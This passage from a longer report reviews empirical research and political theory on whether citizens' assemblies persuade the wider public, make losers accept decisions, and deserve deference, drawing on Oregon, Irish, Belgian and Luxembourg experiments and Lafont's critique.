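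One practical answer is to give members more control. The Dutch climate assembly of 2025 let its members decide, as far as possible, what information they received and which experts and stakeholders they heard, as Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik describe in *The Experts the People Want*. This makes it harder to accuse the organisers of picking the speakers. The organisers still have some influence, because members who are new to a subject may need advice on whom to invite.

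Control over experts also doesn't let members change the question they are asked. It is legitimate to ask an assembly how to meet a target that is already law, and a narrow question may get more useful answers. But if members could not reject the target, nobody should cite their agreement as evidence that an informed public supports it.

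## Does hearing of a recommendation change people's minds?

Most people outside an assembly will see at most a page about what its members concluded. Researchers have tested whether such a page persuades people, usually by showing it to a randomly chosen part of a survey sample and comparing their answers with everyone else's. Unlike the surveys from British Columbia, these experiments can show whether the page caused a difference in opinion. A page written by a panel of citizens changed opinion a lot on some ballot measures and hardly at all on others. Readers seem to respond mainly to what they learn about the measure, and much less to who wrote the page.

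### A small and mixed body of research

The broadest review of the evidence, *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy* (van der Does and Jacquet, 2023), covers 60 studies of "spillover effects" published between 1999 and 2018. Van der Does and Jacquet use this term for lasting effects on participants and any effects on people who did not take part. They consider the evidence for most of these effects tentative because there is so little of it. The studies cover both groups and outcomes ranging from knowledge and opinions to political behaviour and trust, so few of them address any one question, and some of their results conflict. The review did find consistent signs that deliberation can affect people who did not take part, but not enough evidence to say how large the effect usually is.

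Boulianne (2017), in *Mini‐publics and public opinion*, surveyed random samples of 400 people by phone in 2013 and again in 2014, and told some of them about a deliberative mini-public. Hearing about it changed support for some policies but not others. In both years, it also raised people's political efficacy, their sense that they can understand and influence politics, but this can rise without changing their opinion of any policy. The samples were small enough that, if half of each heard about the mini-public, a difference of less than about 10 percentage points could easily be chance. Már and Gastil (2021), in *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics*, list her experiments and two 2018 papers by Ingham and Levin among earlier studies whose results were mixed overall.

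For *Scaling up Deliberation*, Suiter, Muradova and colleagues (2021) surveyed 776 people in Ireland shortly before the 2018 referendum on blasphemy. They condensed the Constitutional Convention's 39-page report into one page, and 13 of the convention's citizen members agreed the summary was fair. A control group saw only the official description of the referendum. Everyone else also read the convention's key findings, its arguments for and against the change, or both. The key findings improved people's answers to three of six factual questions. People who saw the arguments for and against, with or without the findings, learned less on four of the six questions than people who saw the findings alone.

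Reading the findings and the arguments together made people more sympathetic to "people whose lives are very different from your own". Suiter and colleagues describe this as empathy for the other side, although the question did not mention opponents. They did not measure how people intended to vote, so their experiment is evidence about learning and sympathy rather than persuasion.

### Oregon's one-page statement

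Oregon has produced much more evidence, because it made a page like this part of its elections. In 2009 the state legislature created the Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a panel of about 20 to 24 randomly selected voters studies a ballot measure for four or five days. The panel questions campaigners from both sides and independent experts, then writes a one-page statement with its key findings and the best arguments for and against the measure. The state prints this statement in the pamphlet it mails to every registered voter.

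The panel is smaller than a citizens' assembly and doesn't draft the measure. Its statement also makes no recommendation, though it has often shown how many panelists took each side. The Oregon experiments therefore mostly test whether a panel's reasons persuade people.

The first panel met in August 2010 to consider Measure 73, which proposed raising the minimum sentence for certain repeat sex crimes from 100 months to 300 and setting a minimum of 90 days for a third charge of drunk driving. Most of the 24 panelists arrived undecided, and only three supported the measure at the end. According to the statements collected by the Citizens’ Initiative Review (2021), 21 panelists agreed that mandatory minimum sentences had not proven a significant deterrent to these crimes. Twenty agreed that the measure would unintentionally subject 15- to 17-year-olds to minimum sentences of 25 years.

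Gastil and Knobloch (2021), in their *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature*, tested this statement on 431 people who had neither voted nor read the pamphlet. One group read the statement. Of the other three groups, one saw nothing, one saw an introductory letter from the Secretary of State, and one saw the official summary and cost estimate. Among people who had decided how to vote, 40% of those who read the statement supported the measure, compared with 66% to 69% in the other three groups.

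That is a very large effect, but part of it came from people becoming less sure. Only 45% of those who read the statement were ready to say yes or no, compared with 56% of those who saw nothing or just the letter. Counting the undecided, support was about 18% among statement readers and 38% among the others, while opposition was 27% and 18%. The statement lowered support by about 20 points, and roughly half of that drop went to "not sure" rather than "no".

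Gastil and Knobloch had interviewed some of the same people in August, so they could see who changed their minds. Nearly all early opponents stayed opposed whatever they read. Of the early supporters, 71% of those who read the statement still supported the measure, compared with 88% of the rest. The difference was largest among people who had been undecided. In that group, 78% of those who read the statement opposed the measure, compared with 47% of those who didn't.

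This kind of page was probably unusually likely to change minds about Measure 73, because longer sentences for sex offenders sound attractive and many voters would not have guessed that the measure applied to 15-year-olds. A statement that mostly repeated familiar arguments would have given readers less reason to reconsider.

Már and Gastil repeated the test on three ballot measures in 2018. They surveyed 203 people in the Portland area about a bond to pay for affordable housing, 613 in Massachusetts about hospital staffing levels, and 745 in California about rent control. The table also includes the 2010 result, which, unlike the 2018 figures, leaves out undecided voters.

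| Measure | Panel's final view | Support without and with the statement | Public Yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, prison sentences, 2010 | Against (3 of 24 in favour) | About two thirds, 40% | 57% |
| Portland area, housing bond, 2018 | Against, 12 to 8 | 54%, 36% | 59% |
| California, rent control, 2018 | In favour, 12 to 8 | 28%, 33% | 41% |
| Massachusetts, hospital staffing, 2018 | Against, 10 to 7 | No clear difference | 30% |

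In Portland and California, opinion moved towards the panel's view, even though Már and Gastil did not show people how the panelists planned to vote. But the Portland comparison involves only 137 people, so the true effect on support could be anywhere from about 2 to 34 points. The California result narrowly missed statistical significance, even on a lenient test for movement in the expected direction only. Of the four experiments, one shows a large and clear effect, one an effect of very uncertain size, one a borderline effect and one no effect.

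### Do people who learn more change their votes?

The panels are more reliable at teaching people facts. *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments on 13 panels in five American states, in which 10,872 voters judged whether claims about the measures were true. Reading a panel's statement improved their scores by 0.18 standard deviations on average, enough to move somebody from the middle of the group to about the 57th percentile. The share of correct answers rose by about 10 percentage points from 44%, though the paper also puts the figure for readers at about 60%, which doesn't fit a rise of that size. People who read only the panel's statement answered 50% correctly, compared with 44% for people who read only the official guide.

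Democrats and Republicans learned about the same amount. Ársælsson and Gastil's reanalysis of the same data, *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics* (2025), also found no difference by sex, age, education or interest in politics. White readers learned slightly more than Asian, Black and Hispanic readers. Among white people, the share who were confident of a correct answer was about 10 percentage points higher for those who read a statement than for those who did not. Among Hispanic people, the difference was 7 points. Ársælsson and Gastil suspect that minority readers doubted whether such small panels included people like them, but could not test this.

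These gains in knowledge are weak evidence of persuasion, because knowledge and voting intentions did not change together. Measure 73 was the only one of the 13 cases in which reading the statement did not improve knowledge, yet its statement had the largest measured effect on voting intentions. In Massachusetts, readers went from wrong to right on average, but their voting intentions stayed the same. Perhaps the true-or-false questions on Measure 73 did not cover the facts that mattered to people, or perhaps the statement made them give more weight to facts they already knew. In Massachusetts, people may have learned things that did not bear on their reasons for voting. So a developer or government cannot show that the public agrees with a panel by reporting how much the public learned from its work.

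Switzerland and Finland have tried similar voting aids, but the pooled results come only from the United States. In the Finnish experiment described earlier, as in Massachusetts, people learned facts without changing their attitudes.

### The verdict, the reasons or the people

An outsider could learn what a panel concluded, why it reached that conclusion, or who its members were. None of these studies compared the effects of all three on the same measure, so they can only be compared across experiments with different topics and samples.

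The best evidence that a verdict can persuade people without reasons comes from *Are voters influenced by the results of a consensus conference*. In five studies, researchers told people how a consensus conference, another kind of deliberative mini-public, had changed the opinions of the citizens who attended, but gave them no new information about the merits of the policies. Opinion still shifted on several of the policies, but not all.

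In Oregon, voters took much less notice of the panel's verdict. Gastil and Knobloch found that more than half of the people who had read a 2010 statement did not know which side the panel had taken. Most of those who tried to remember got it wrong, and most said the verdict made no difference to them. Suiter and colleagues cite a later review of the American experiments, which found that seeing the panel's vote did not by itself predict a change in people's judgments.

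A small majority of the second Oregon panel of 2010 supported Measure 74, which would have set up a supply system for medical marijuana. But in a phone survey, voters who had read the panel's statement were less likely to support the measure than other pamphlet readers, even after Gastil and Knobloch allowed for differences in age, education, income and values. Those who read the statement clearly weren't following the panel's verdict. However, they had chosen to read it, and the analysis covered only 113 people, so this is much weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

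These findings may be compatible. People in the consensus conference studies had little other information, while an Oregon voter saw the panel's count next to its reasons, in the middle of a campaign. If that explains the difference, a verdict without reasons should work best on unfamiliar subjects and lose influence once people have arguments to consider. Hearing that people changed their minds after studying the evidence may also be more persuasive than hearing how many ended up on each side.

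Describing the members and their work seems to do even less. Már and Gastil showed the California statement to 554 people and randomly varied whether it included each of four details: that the panel was randomly selected, met for four days, heard independent experts, and heard advocates from both sides. Supporters of assemblies usually stress these features. None of the four clearly changed how people intended to vote or how much they learned, and none increased their trust in such panels.

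People who read that the panel had heard advocates from both sides trusted mini-publics slightly less, by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. This difference could well be due to chance. Már and Gastil estimated 12 effects in this test, and even if none were real, there would be a 46% chance of at least one false positive, assuming the tests are independent. Everyone in the experiment read some description of the panel, so it shows that extra detail adds little, but it can't show what would happen if people didn't know that citizens had written the page.

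This result is a problem for the argument that outsiders would probably have agreed with the panel because people like them looked into the question. If outsiders reasoned this way, learning that the panel was random and took its time should have made its statement more persuasive. The California experiment tests this better than the British Columbia correlations do, though it changed only a few words in a survey.

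### Who trusts the panels, and does it matter?

Most people have no settled opinion of mini-publics. Across the three 2018 surveys, the average trust score was 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, and on each question between 33% and 42% of respondents were unsure. Only 25% trusted a mini-public to make decisions on behalf of the wider public, and 39% did not. Republicans were less trusting than Democrats, and this was the largest gap between groups. Older, richer and white respondents were also slightly less trusting.

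Már and Gastil expected a statement to have more influence on people who trusted mini-publics, but they found no evidence of this for votes or knowledge. The larger pooled study found that people with more faith in discussion among ordinary citizens learned somewhat more, but this result concerns only learning. Together, the results suggest that a good argument from a panel can still persuade a sceptic, as a good argument from anyone else could.

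Trust may matter more to whether people read the page at all or believe it is neutral. *Empowering Voters through Better Information*, an evaluation of the 2014 panels, includes interviews with 40 Oregon voters, many of whom wanted to know who the panelists were, how the organisers had recruited them and where their information came from. One liked the idea but thought it "doesn't seem transparent". Voters get little of this information from the pamphlet, because Oregon law (*ORS 250.141*) limits its description of the process to 150 words, followed by a notice that the opinions are not the state's.

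In a separate test, about a hundred voters who had never heard of the Review read one of two statements from 2014, each a page written by randomly chosen citizens with arguments from both sides. Most wanted to know more about who had sponsored and organised the Review. Of those who read the statement on labelling genetically modified food, 49% thought its key findings were biased against the measure and 30% thought they were biased in favour.

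Much of this research comes from a group around John Gastil, who was among the first to propose such panels. He has published both favourable and unfavourable results, but experiments by researchers unconnected to the Review would be useful.

### Why a large effect can disappear in a vote

In an experiment, researchers put the page in front of people. In an election, most voters may never see it. The effect on the total vote is roughly

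**change in the total = share of voters who know of the assembly × effect on those voters.**

If an assembly's endorsement raises support by 20 percentage points among voters who know about it, and a third of voters do, total support rises by 20/3, or just under 7 points. The table shows other combinations.

| Share of voters who know | 10-point effect | 20-point effect | 30-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|
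| One fifth | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| One third | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10 |
| One half | 5 | 10 | 15 |

An opposing campaign can easily cancel this gain. If opponents reach three quarters of voters and lower support among them by 10 points, the proposal loses 7.5 points overall, more than the assembly added in the first example.

The same thing happened in a real election, with Measure 73. The experiment suggested that the statement could turn a large majority for the measure into a minority, but it passed with 57% of the vote. Gastil and Knobloch tried to reconcile the two results with rough estimates of who had read the statement.

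| Voters' contact with the Measure 73 statement | Share of voters | Support for the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of it | 60% | 66% |
| Partly considered it | 20% | 50% |
| Read it thoroughly | 20% | 35% |

On these figures, support was 31 points lower among thorough readers than among people who were unaware of the statement, but the overall result was only about 9 points lower than if everybody had been unaware. A similar calculation for Measure 74 gives an effect of about 3 points. Gastil and Knobloch chose the estimates partly to fit the election results, so they illustrate how a large effect can shrink but don't confirm its exact size.

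Awareness of the Review grew as Oregonians became used to it. Among people who had already voted when interviewers called, 40% had heard of it in 2010, 52% in 2012 and 54% in 2014. The share who had also read at least one statement rose from 29% to 43% and then 44%, although the 29% comes from only 68 people. Oregon reached this level by mailing the statement to every voter in a pamphlet that most of them already use. A typical assembly has no such way to reach people, and even in Oregon over half of voters did not read a statement.

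The voters who read the page may also not be the ones it would influence most. The Measure 73 experiment had its largest effect on undecided people. But in the 2010 phone survey, 58% of readers who knew a lot about politics said a statement had made them consider something new, compared with 37% of those who knew little. If undecided voters tend to follow politics less closely, many of them will miss the page or get little from it.

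The experiments measured opinion within minutes of reading, and the effect may fade before polling day, as most of the shifts in Dallas faded within ten months. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* argues that taking part in deliberation is likely to have more effect than seeing others deliberate, and proposes organising it for many more people. This would avoid relying on a single page, but it would take far more of people's time.

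A small overall effect can still decide a close vote. British Columbia's 2005 proposal fell 2.3 points short of the required 60%. If knowing about the assembly really raised support by 20 points, informing another 12% of voters would have been enough. Ontario's proposal fell 13 points short of even a simple majority, so closing that gap would have required informing another two thirds of voters.

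## Do losers accept a decision more readily when an assembly was involved?

An assembly that changes few minds could still be useful if it makes people more willing to live with decisions they dislike. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people react to an invented decision. On average, people on the losing side think a decision is somewhat fairer, and are slightly more willing to accept it, if an assembly took part. The gain shrinks or turns into a loss if the government ignores the assembly's advice. It also shrinks if people learn that the members were not representative of the public.

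### Why losers might care about the procedure

The idea comes from procedural fairness theory, which holds that people judge a decision partly by how it was made. If they think the procedure was fair, they feel morally obliged to accept the result, even when it goes against them. Such willing acceptance matters because every rule has opponents, and making them comply through punishments or rewards is expensive and sometimes wrong.

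Having a say in a procedure is much of what makes it seem fair. Hardly anyone gets to speak at a citizens' assembly, so the theory needs another reason why outsiders would see it as fair. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022) suggest two in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*. Outsiders may feel that the members speak for them, or they may take the cost and effort of an assembly as a sign that the government cares what citizens think.

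The second possibility also implies a risk, because a government that asks for advice and then ignores it may look insincere. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite a laboratory game by Hibbing and Theiss-Morse in which one player divided $20 and always kept $17. The other players got $3 whether or not they had a chance to speak first. Those who had spoken were less satisfied and thought the divider was less fair than those who had not.

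### Testing people with an invented defeat

In 2020 and 2021, Germann et al. ran an experiment with 1,309 Irish citizens. Participants read about a proposal to pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week, which would replace most other welfare benefits and require higher taxes. They said whether they agreed with it, then read an account of how Ireland had decided on it.

A third of the participants read that no assembly took part, a third that an assembly had recommended what they wanted, and a third that it had recommended the opposite. Half of each group read that parliament made the final decision, and half that voters made it in a referendum. The decision always went against the participant, so supporters of a basic income read that Ireland had rejected it, and opponents read that Ireland had introduced it. All participants then rated how fair the procedure was and how willing they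 were to accept the decision, both from 0 to 10.

The researchers assigned the versions at random. They made everyone lose because winners generally approve of a decision whatever the procedure, and their approval would have hidden the procedure's effect.

A fictitious scenario can't show how people behave when a decision affects them, because participants who accept an imaginary tax rise on a questionnaire don't have to pay it. Participants also gave their ratings minutes after reading about a single decision, so the ratings are weak evidence of how people would feel after a government had ignored several assemblies in a row. As in the experiments on persuasion, participants were told about the assembly, but 22% could not correctly recall afterwards whether one had taken part, and 40% got the final decision wrong. The results were similar among those who remembered everything.

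### What happens when the government overrules the assembly?

Across all versions, an assembly raised fairness ratings by 0.70 points and acceptance by 0.36. The increase in acceptance is 14% of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile. The table shows the average rating in each version, calculated from Germann et al.'s estimates.

| Final decision by | Rating | No assembly | Assembly overruled | Assembly's advice followed |
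|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Fairness | 4.70 | 5.01 | 5.94 |
| Parliament | Acceptance | 5.52 | 5.58 | 6.32 |
| Referendum | Fairness | 6.30 | 6.88 | 6.94 |
| Referendum | Acceptance | 6.79 | 7.00 | 7.12 |

When results are averaged over decisions by parliament and by referendum, an assembly whose recommendation was followed raised fairness ratings by 0.96 points (37% of a standard deviation) and acceptance by 0.58 (22%). An overruled assembly raised fairness ratings by 0.45 and neither clearly raised nor lowered acceptance. Holding a referendum had a larger effect than either kind of assembly, raising fairness ratings by about 1.5 points and acceptance by about 1.2. Germann et al. ask whether assemblies are worth their cost if the aim is to make decisions seem legitimate.

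The researchers had expected people to mind more when politicians overruled an assembly than when voters did, but found no significant difference. That test compared an overruled assembly with no assembly at all. When an overruled assembly was instead compared with one whose advice was followed, fairness ratings were 0.93 points lower if parliament made the decision, but only 0.06 points lower if voters did.

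A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that chance alone would produce a difference this large in about one in a hundred experiments. The pattern for acceptance is similar but weaker. Germann et al. did not plan this comparison in advance, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment. If the result holds up, an AI company that keeps the final say risks more by overruling an assembly than a government does by leaving the decision to voters.

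The design also leaves some doubt about why honouring the recommendation helped. Because every participant lost, the assembly had always disagreed with them when its advice was followed and agreed with them when it was overruled. Participants may have rated the procedure higher when the advice was followed because the authorities had respected the assembly, or because the decision seemed more reasonable once they learned that ordinary citizens had studied the question and reached the same conclusion. Changes of opinion about the basic income don't explain the result, because they were equally likely in all six groups.

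The gains came from people with little trust in politicians (5 or less out of 10). Among people with more trust, an assembly made no difference even when its advice was followed. This is encouraging if assemblies are meant to reach people who are unhappy with politics, though results for subgroups are less certain than results for the whole sample. How strongly people felt about the basic income and how important they thought it was made no clear difference.

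The Netherlands and Sweden show a similar average gain. *Process vs. Outcome?* (Werner and Marien, 2020) draws on twelve experiments with 5,352 people in the two countries. On average, participants saw participatory procedures as fairer than the way representatives normally decide. Werner and Marien argue that researchers should make this comparison rather than compare participatory procedures with an ideal.

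### Can an assembly make things worse?

Van Dijk and Lefevere found that involving an assembly can make losers accept a decision more readily. In 2020 they surveyed 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Some read an invented newspaper article in which the government asked 50 randomly chosen citizens how to spend an extra €10 million on transport. The citizens recommended two measures. Depending on the version of the article, the government adopted both, one or neither, and replaced any it dropped with its own. Others read that the government had decided without an assembly.

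When the government adopted both of the assembly's measures, people rated the decision 0.64 points higher for fairness on a scale from 1 to 7 than when the government decided alone, and their willingness to accept it was 0.45 points higher on the same scale. When the government adopted neither measure, ratings were lower than if it had held no assembly, by 0.64 points for fairness, 0.53 for acceptance and about a quarter of a point for trust in the government.

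Honouring a recommendation helped in both the Irish and Belgian experiments, but ignoring it did harm only in the Belgian one. One possible reason is that the Belgian sample included people who got what they wanted as well as people who didn't. Another is that the overruled assembly in the Irish experiment had always taken the participant's side, which may have been some consolation. The Belgian government had also set up the assembly itself and then replaced its choices, which looks more like a broken promise than a no vote in a referendum does. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

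Partial adoption is probably the most important outcome in practice. It happened in about half of the OECD's cases, and in about eight in ten of the 39 participatory processes in a Spanish study that Van Dijk and Lefevere cite. In their own experiment, adopting only one of the assembly's two recommendations left support lower than holding no assembly, by 0.15 to 0.32 points depending on the question. They treat this result as exploratory. It may also depend on there being only two recommendations, since rejecting one meant rejecting half of the assembly's work.

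The French climate convention is a real case in which the government adopted much less of what was recommended. By a count that Germann et al. cite, it rejected 53% of the recommendations and watered down or otherwise modified another 37%, leaving about one in ten unchanged. The count does not show how many people in France knew this or what they thought of it. The Irish and Belgian experiments do not show how people react to modified recommendations either, because the governments in them either adopted a recommendation or dropped it. A government that waters down a proposal, as Ireland's did with the care amendment, can still claim to have listened, and its critics can say that it did not.

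### Does it matter who the members are?

Assemblies seldom match the public exactly. Micha Germann's *Mini publics lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs* reports an experiment with 1,308 people in Ireland that tested how much this matters to losers. The experiment used the basic income proposal again, and parliament always decided against what the participant wanted. When there was an assembly, parliament always followed its recommendation.

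The versions differed in how they described the members. Some participants read that the assembly closely matched the population. Others read that either graduates or people who had started out on the opposite side from the participant were overrepresented by 5 or 20 percentage points. The table shows the change compared with a decision by parliament alone, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Members of the assembly | Fairness | Acceptance |
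|---|---|---|
| Closely matched the population | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| 5 points too many graduates | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| 20 points too many graduates | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| 5 points too many from the other side | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| 20 points too many from the other side | –0.01 | –0.01 |

The gain from a closely matched assembly was about 60% of a standard deviation. A 5-point mismatch roughly halved it. A 20-point surplus of graduates left a small gain, and only a 20-point surplus of people from the other side eliminated it. The comparable gains in the earlier Irish experiment were smaller, at 47% of a standard deviation for fairness and 31% for acceptance, perhaps because participants were not told how well the assembly matched the population.

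This standard is hard to meet. Even if organisers drew 100 members at random from an evenly split public and everyone they drew attended, more than a third of such assemblies would differ from the public by at least 5 points. Half of the gain could therefore be lost by chance alone.

The effect would disappear only if people found out that the assembly was unbalanced. Germann told participants the exact figures, but real assemblies rarely get such scrutiny. The Irish media, for example, hardly discussed the surplus of graduates in the 2016–18 assembly. But on a contested question, opponents have a good reason to publicise such figures. Germann recommends that organisers balance assemblies on members' opinions of the policy as well as on traits like age, which they seldom do. The Dutch climate assembly is an exception. Sipma and Jacobs's *Representativeness of Deliberative Mini-Publics and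 Perceived Legitimacy* describes how its organisers considered people's opinions on climate change when choosing members.

People reacted much less to facts about a real assembly in Luxembourg. The government set up a climate assembly of 60 members in 2022, and while it was meeting, researchers surveyed 2,250 residents. Most of them read one true fact comparing the assembly's members with the population. One group read, for example, that 80% of members were satisfied with the government, compared with 60% of the public. The researchers then asked residents how likely they were to accept recommendations from an assembly like this one. None of the six facts significantly changed the average answer, which was 6.2 out of 10 among people who read none of them.

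Some groups may still have reacted. People who had been neutral or sceptical in an earlier survey became more willing to accept the recommendations, from 5.9 to 6.4, after reading that the assembly had the right proportion of Luxembourg nationals. People who had been favourable became less willing after reading that it had too few members with less education, too many government supporters, or too many people who put the environment before jobs. But these four results come from twelve comparisons, and none would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

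In the Luxembourg experiment, the assembly had not yet made any recommendations, so nobody had lost. Participants in the Irish experiment knew that they had lost, and some also learned that the assembly had been tilted against them. People may pay little attention to an assembly's membership until it produces something they dislike.

### Are people looking for members like themselves?

People outside an assembly may support it partly because they see themselves in its members. *How minipublics can help democracy*, by Van Dijk, Pow and Marien, reports a survey of 1,018 people in Northern Ireland who read about a real one-day assembly on whether the region should leave the United Kingdom. Those who saw the members as "people like them" were more supportive of the assembly and its results. People who thought politicians were unlike them were also more supportive of assemblies.

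These are correlations and have the same weakness as the British Columbia surveys, because people who already like assemblies may be more likely to see the members as similar to themselves.

The experiments suggest that people outside an assembly care whether it is fair to everyone at least as much as whether it includes people like them. In the Irish experiment, graduates reacted to a surplus of graduates in much the same way as everyone else, although it gave people like them more seats. In Luxembourg, highly educated people became almost a full point less willing to accept the recommendations when they learned that less educated people were underrepresented in the assembly. Less educated people did not clearly react to the same fact.

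People don't always agree on what makes an assembly fair. In *Mini-Publics in Deeply Divided Societies*, Germann, Mueller and Pow asked Belgians about nine features of an assembly and found agreement on most of them. But the Dutch-speaking majority wanted seats in proportion to population and decisions by simple majority, while the French-speaking minority wanted equal numbers from each group and a larger majority for decisions. An assembly that mirrored Belgium's population would satisfy the Dutch speakers, but the French speakers might see it as another body in which they were outnumbered.

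### How much power do outsiders want an assembly to have?

People mostly dislike the idea of making an assembly's recommendations binding, even if honouring them makes decisions more acceptable. In a 2019 conjoint experiment at the University of Stuttgart, 167 students compared pairs of imaginary assemblies and rated how justified each one was from 1 to 7. The assemblies' features varied at random, which allowed researchers to estimate how much each feature affected the ratings.

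The students gave their lowest ratings to assemblies whose decisions were binding. They gave their highest ratings to assemblies that advised elected politicians, and their second highest to those whose advice went to a referendum. They rated assemblies with randomly chosen members about half a point higher than assemblies of volunteers. They also liked large assemblies and those that included officials as well as citizens.

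A clear majority of 64% inside the assembly was better than a narrow one of 52%, but 88% was no better than 64%. This is only one small experiment, but it suggests that near-unanimous votes, like those in Ontario or in Ireland on the family amendment, may do little more than a clear majority to improve outsiders' opinion of an assembly.

Social science students know more about assemblies than most people, and about half of this group had come across them before, but the main finding seems to hold more widely. Bächtiger's *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal* reports experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland in which people were very reluctant to give assemblies real power. They also wanted extra safeguards, such as a large membership or a large majority for any recommendation. Support for more powerful assemblies was higher among people who had taken part in one, and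 among those who trusted their fellow citizens but not politicians.

Many people therefore want an assembly to advise without deciding, but think less of a decision when the government rejects the advice. These preferences are compatible, because someone can want politicians to keep the final say and still expect a good reason when they overrule the assembly. Neither the Irish nor the Belgian experiment tested whether giving such a reason would reduce this disapproval, which would be useful to know because explaining a decision takes a government little effort.

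### Does it help to hear from the people who disagreed?

An organiser could also try to make losing easier to accept by letting people hear why others wanted a different result. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested this with 181 people in the United States. They all voted on three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half had first spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions.

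Some participants then saw a chart of people who had given such interviews, arranged by how strongly an AI model predicted they would support the proposal. They had to open the profiles of three people, one each with low, medium and high predicted support, and could hear recorded clips of them describing their experiences. The other participants skipped this step. All the participants then learned that the decision had gone against them. The researchers had chosen the people on the chart so that their average opinion matched the decision.

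Among participants who had not been interviewed, the chart and recordings raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how it was reached by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, a borderline result. Measured support for the policies did not change, which suggests that the chart and recordings helped people accept a decision without persuading them it was right.

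The effect on trust was much smaller among people who had been interviewed, at about 0.18 standard deviations. The interview made people feel more heard, but Fulay and colleagues suggest it may also have made them more invested in the outcome, so losing felt worse. The players who spoke up before receiving their $3 reacted similarly. Such an effect would be a problem for any organiser who hopes to win acceptance by consulting as many people as possible.

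Some of the gain may not have come from the recordings. The comparison group saw little more than the result, and in a later interview one member called the process rigged. Seeing how others had voted might alone have reassured people. The experiment added the chart, the life stories and the voices all at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

The participants were also crowd-workers, paid $10 an hour to take part in online research, and none of them would have to live under the decisions. They had voted themselves, which gave them a more direct part in the process than people outside an assembly have. In a more realistic test, an assembly would publish recordings of members from both sides along with its recommendation, show the recordings to a random sample of the public, and survey the opponents after a real decision had gone against them.

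## Should people who did not deliberate defer to those who did?

Deferring to an assembly means adopting or obeying its judgement without working through its reasons. The experiments show how far outsiders defer and how they feel about the result, but not whether they should defer.

On the classic account of the theory that inspired citizens' assemblies, a decision is legitimate to the extent that everyone subject to it has deliberated about it and agrees on reflection. In *Legitimacy problems in deliberative democracy*, Parkinson (2003) takes this definition from the political theorist John Dryzek and observes that no complex society could plausibly meet it. In a country of ten million adults, letting each person speak for five minutes would take 95 years without breaks. An assembly makes deliberation possible by leaving out nearly everyone, so by the theory's own standard its decision has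 no legitimacy for the people it left out. In *The legitimation of deliberative democracy*, Parkinson adds that some people would choose not to deliberate even if they could.

His tentative solution is representation, in which a few people deliberate on behalf of the rest, though he admits that this has its own problems. Much of the later debate is about whether people drawn by lot can represent others who never chose them and may disagree with them.

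### Lafont's argument

Lafont thinks they can't, at least if the assembly has the power to decide. Her argument has four steps:

1. Whoever imposes a decision on people owes them reasons that they can accept.
2. Deliberation changes the members' minds, so their verdict is not what people outside the assembly now think.
3. An outsider cannot tell whether she would have changed her mind in the same way.
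4. If she has to obey anyway, she is deferring blindly, and people who defer blindly do not govern themselves.

Citizens who make a law owe others reasons for it because they force it on people who have an equal right to make laws. Scientists only want the right answer, so they can ignore a view that they disproved long ago. Lafont's example in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) is a mother who forbids her son to text while driving. The facts support her rule, but she still owes him an explanation that answers his concerns, so that he can follow the rule because he sees the point of it. If she forbids him to eat a vegan diet, the same duty requires her to consider his arguments, and she may find that they are better than hers.

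Lafont writes that once an assembly's members have changed their minds and disagree with the public, it would be "a clear case of usurpation" to present their voice as the people's. She thinks this is harder to notice than when a politician claims to speak for the people, because the members really did resemble the public at the start.

She also thinks that bypassing the public causes problems later. The philosopher Philip Pettit imagines a country where mild prison sentences work well until an offender who got community service commits a horrific crime. Politicians then win votes by demanding harsher punishment. Pettit would protect sentencing policy by giving it to a commission that includes experts and representatives of the public. Lafont replies that voters who have never heard the case for mild sentences will be just as easy to provoke next time. She doubts that any campaign of this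 kind could restore the death penalty in Europe, where most people have made up their minds against it. Oregon's vote for longer prison sentences fits her account, since most voters never saw the panel's case against them.

### When is deference blind?

Lafont accepts that citizens must leave most decisions to representatives, and she does not object to deference in general. Her critics understood "blind" deference in different ways, so she later separated three meanings of "blind."

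Deference is politically blind if you have no reason to expect the other person's decision to match the one you would make given your values and the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers in this way. Deference is reflectively blind if you have no reason of any kind for choosing the person you defer to, and informationally blind if you know nothing about the issue.

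Deference can be blind in one sense and not in another. A worker who knows nothing about pension law but follows a union whose aims she shares is informationally blind, yet she has good reason to expect a decision she would agree with. Someone who obeys a panel because it has a record of being right has thought about whom to follow, but she is politically blind if the panel's values might be the opposite of hers. Lafont is troubled only by political blindness, which she defines strictly. Deference is not blind in this sense if the person has even a weak reason to expect that she would agree with the decision.

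She objects to assemblies that replace public debate, and describes three main ways assemblies could improve it. In a contestatory use, an assembly disagrees with majority opinion, and a minority cites its verdict to get the majority to reconsider. In a vigilant use, the assembly sides with the public against existing law, which puts pressure on politicians. Lafont's example is background checks for gun buyers in the United States, which she says have 85% support but cannot get through the legislature. An assembly that studied the proposal and still backed it would rebut the excuse that people support it only because they don't understand it. An anticipatory use is for matters the public has barely heard of, such as gene editing or a trade agreement negotiated in secret. The assembly's main job there is to tell people what is at stake.

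### What the public would think

Fishkin's claim that a deliberative poll shows what the public would think if it deliberated appeals to hypothetical consent, the idea that people would have agreed to something even though they have not. His argument is strongest as a comparison with ordinary polls. A government that wants to follow public opinion has to measure it somehow. Both kinds of poll question a small sample and leave most people out, so the government has no obvious reason to prefer the sample that has not thought about the question.

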